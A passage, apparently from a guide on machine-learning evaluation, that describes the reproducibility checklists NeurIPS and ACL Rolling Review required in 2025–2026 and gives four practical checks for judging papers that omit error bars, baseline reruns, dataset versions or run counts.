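Bartoš and colleagues would rather use a benchmark to rule out poor methods and identify when each of the others works than to pick a single best method. Their prototype shows that such a benchmark is feasible, but not yet that its rankings hold up better than those in ordinary papers. Testing that would require checking how the same methods perform in later studies by other teams, as Buchka and colleagues did for methods that process DNA data.

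### What major conferences required in 2026

Conferences mostly required authors to disclose how they ran their experiments rather than follow a particular protocol. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejected papers without review if they lacked its checklist. Authors had to answer each checklist question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and briefly justify each answer.

NeurIPS asked authors questions that cover several causes of inflated gains. It asked how they chose hyperparameters, which version of a dataset they used, and whether the project took more computing than the reported experiments, for example because some runs failed. Authors who gave error bars also had to say what variation the bars represent and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

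Answering "no" was generally not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS allowed authors to leave out error bars if computing them took too much computation. It encouraged authors to release code but did not require it unless the code was central to the contribution. None of the 16 questions covered whether the authors had rerun the baseline, tuned it as much as their own method or registered a plan. The researchers in the running example could therefore have completed the checklist honestly without fixing their comparison, although reviewers could have taken their answers into account.

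ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, has a similar checklist and rejects submissions that systematically leave answers unexplained. Starting with EMNLP 2025, the answers for accepted papers become public (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so readers can check them against the papers.

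NeurIPS also gave researchers more reason to check other people's results. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) made an existing reproducibility challenge an official conference track and welcomed both confirmations and failures to reproduce. NeurIPS told reviewers of ordinary papers that new insights from evaluating existing methods count as original work. Authors could also label a paper as a negative result, but the finding then had to be surprising and important, so a report that one more new method fails to beat its baseline would rarely qualify.

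### How to read an incomplete paper

Readers often have to judge a paper that leaves out half of this information. They can learn a lot from four checks.

The quickest way to get a confidence interval for the accuracy gap is to compute it from the number of test examples. For two accuracies near 90%, each measured separately on *n* examples, the 95% margin for the gap is about 83/√*n* percentage points.

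| Test examples | Approximate margin for the gap |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.6 |
| 5,000 | ±1.2 |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 |

A 3.0-point gap on 200 examples is well inside the margin of error, although the true margin is probably smaller if both methods labelled the same examples. Readers can also use the scores to spot a wrong or missing number. On 200 examples, a single model's accuracy must be a multiple of 0.5%, so a score of 91.7% must be an average over several runs, a result from a different test set or a mistake.

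Next, the reader can check whether the authors reran the baseline. If its score matches an earlier paper's to the last decimal place, they probably copied it. If they reran it, the reader should check whether they first reproduced the published score and how many settings they tried for each method. If the rerun baseline scores well below its published score on the same data, the new method's lead may come from a poor rerun.

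Two versions of a dataset can share a name. To check that both papers used the same data, the reader can compare the version number, the number of training and test examples, the class balance, the label noise and how the features were prepared. If any of these differ, the earlier paper's baseline score is not a fair comparison.

Last, the reader should count the training runs of each method. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* calls for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the range of hyperparameters considered, so a paper that omits these falls short of a basic standard. The reader also needs to know whether a "±" gives the standard deviation or the standard error. Suppose a paper reports 91.0 ± 0.7 for the new method and 89.0 ± 0.7 for the baseline, with five runs of each. If 0.7 is the standard deviation, the gap is 2.0 ± 1.0 points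 (95% confidence interval), and the new method is probably better. If it is the standard error, the gap is 2.0 ± 2.3 points and could be due to chance.

A paper that fails these checks may still describe a better method. If the authors released the modified data or the generator, a reader's most useful next step is to run the baseline on the released data or the data the generator produces.
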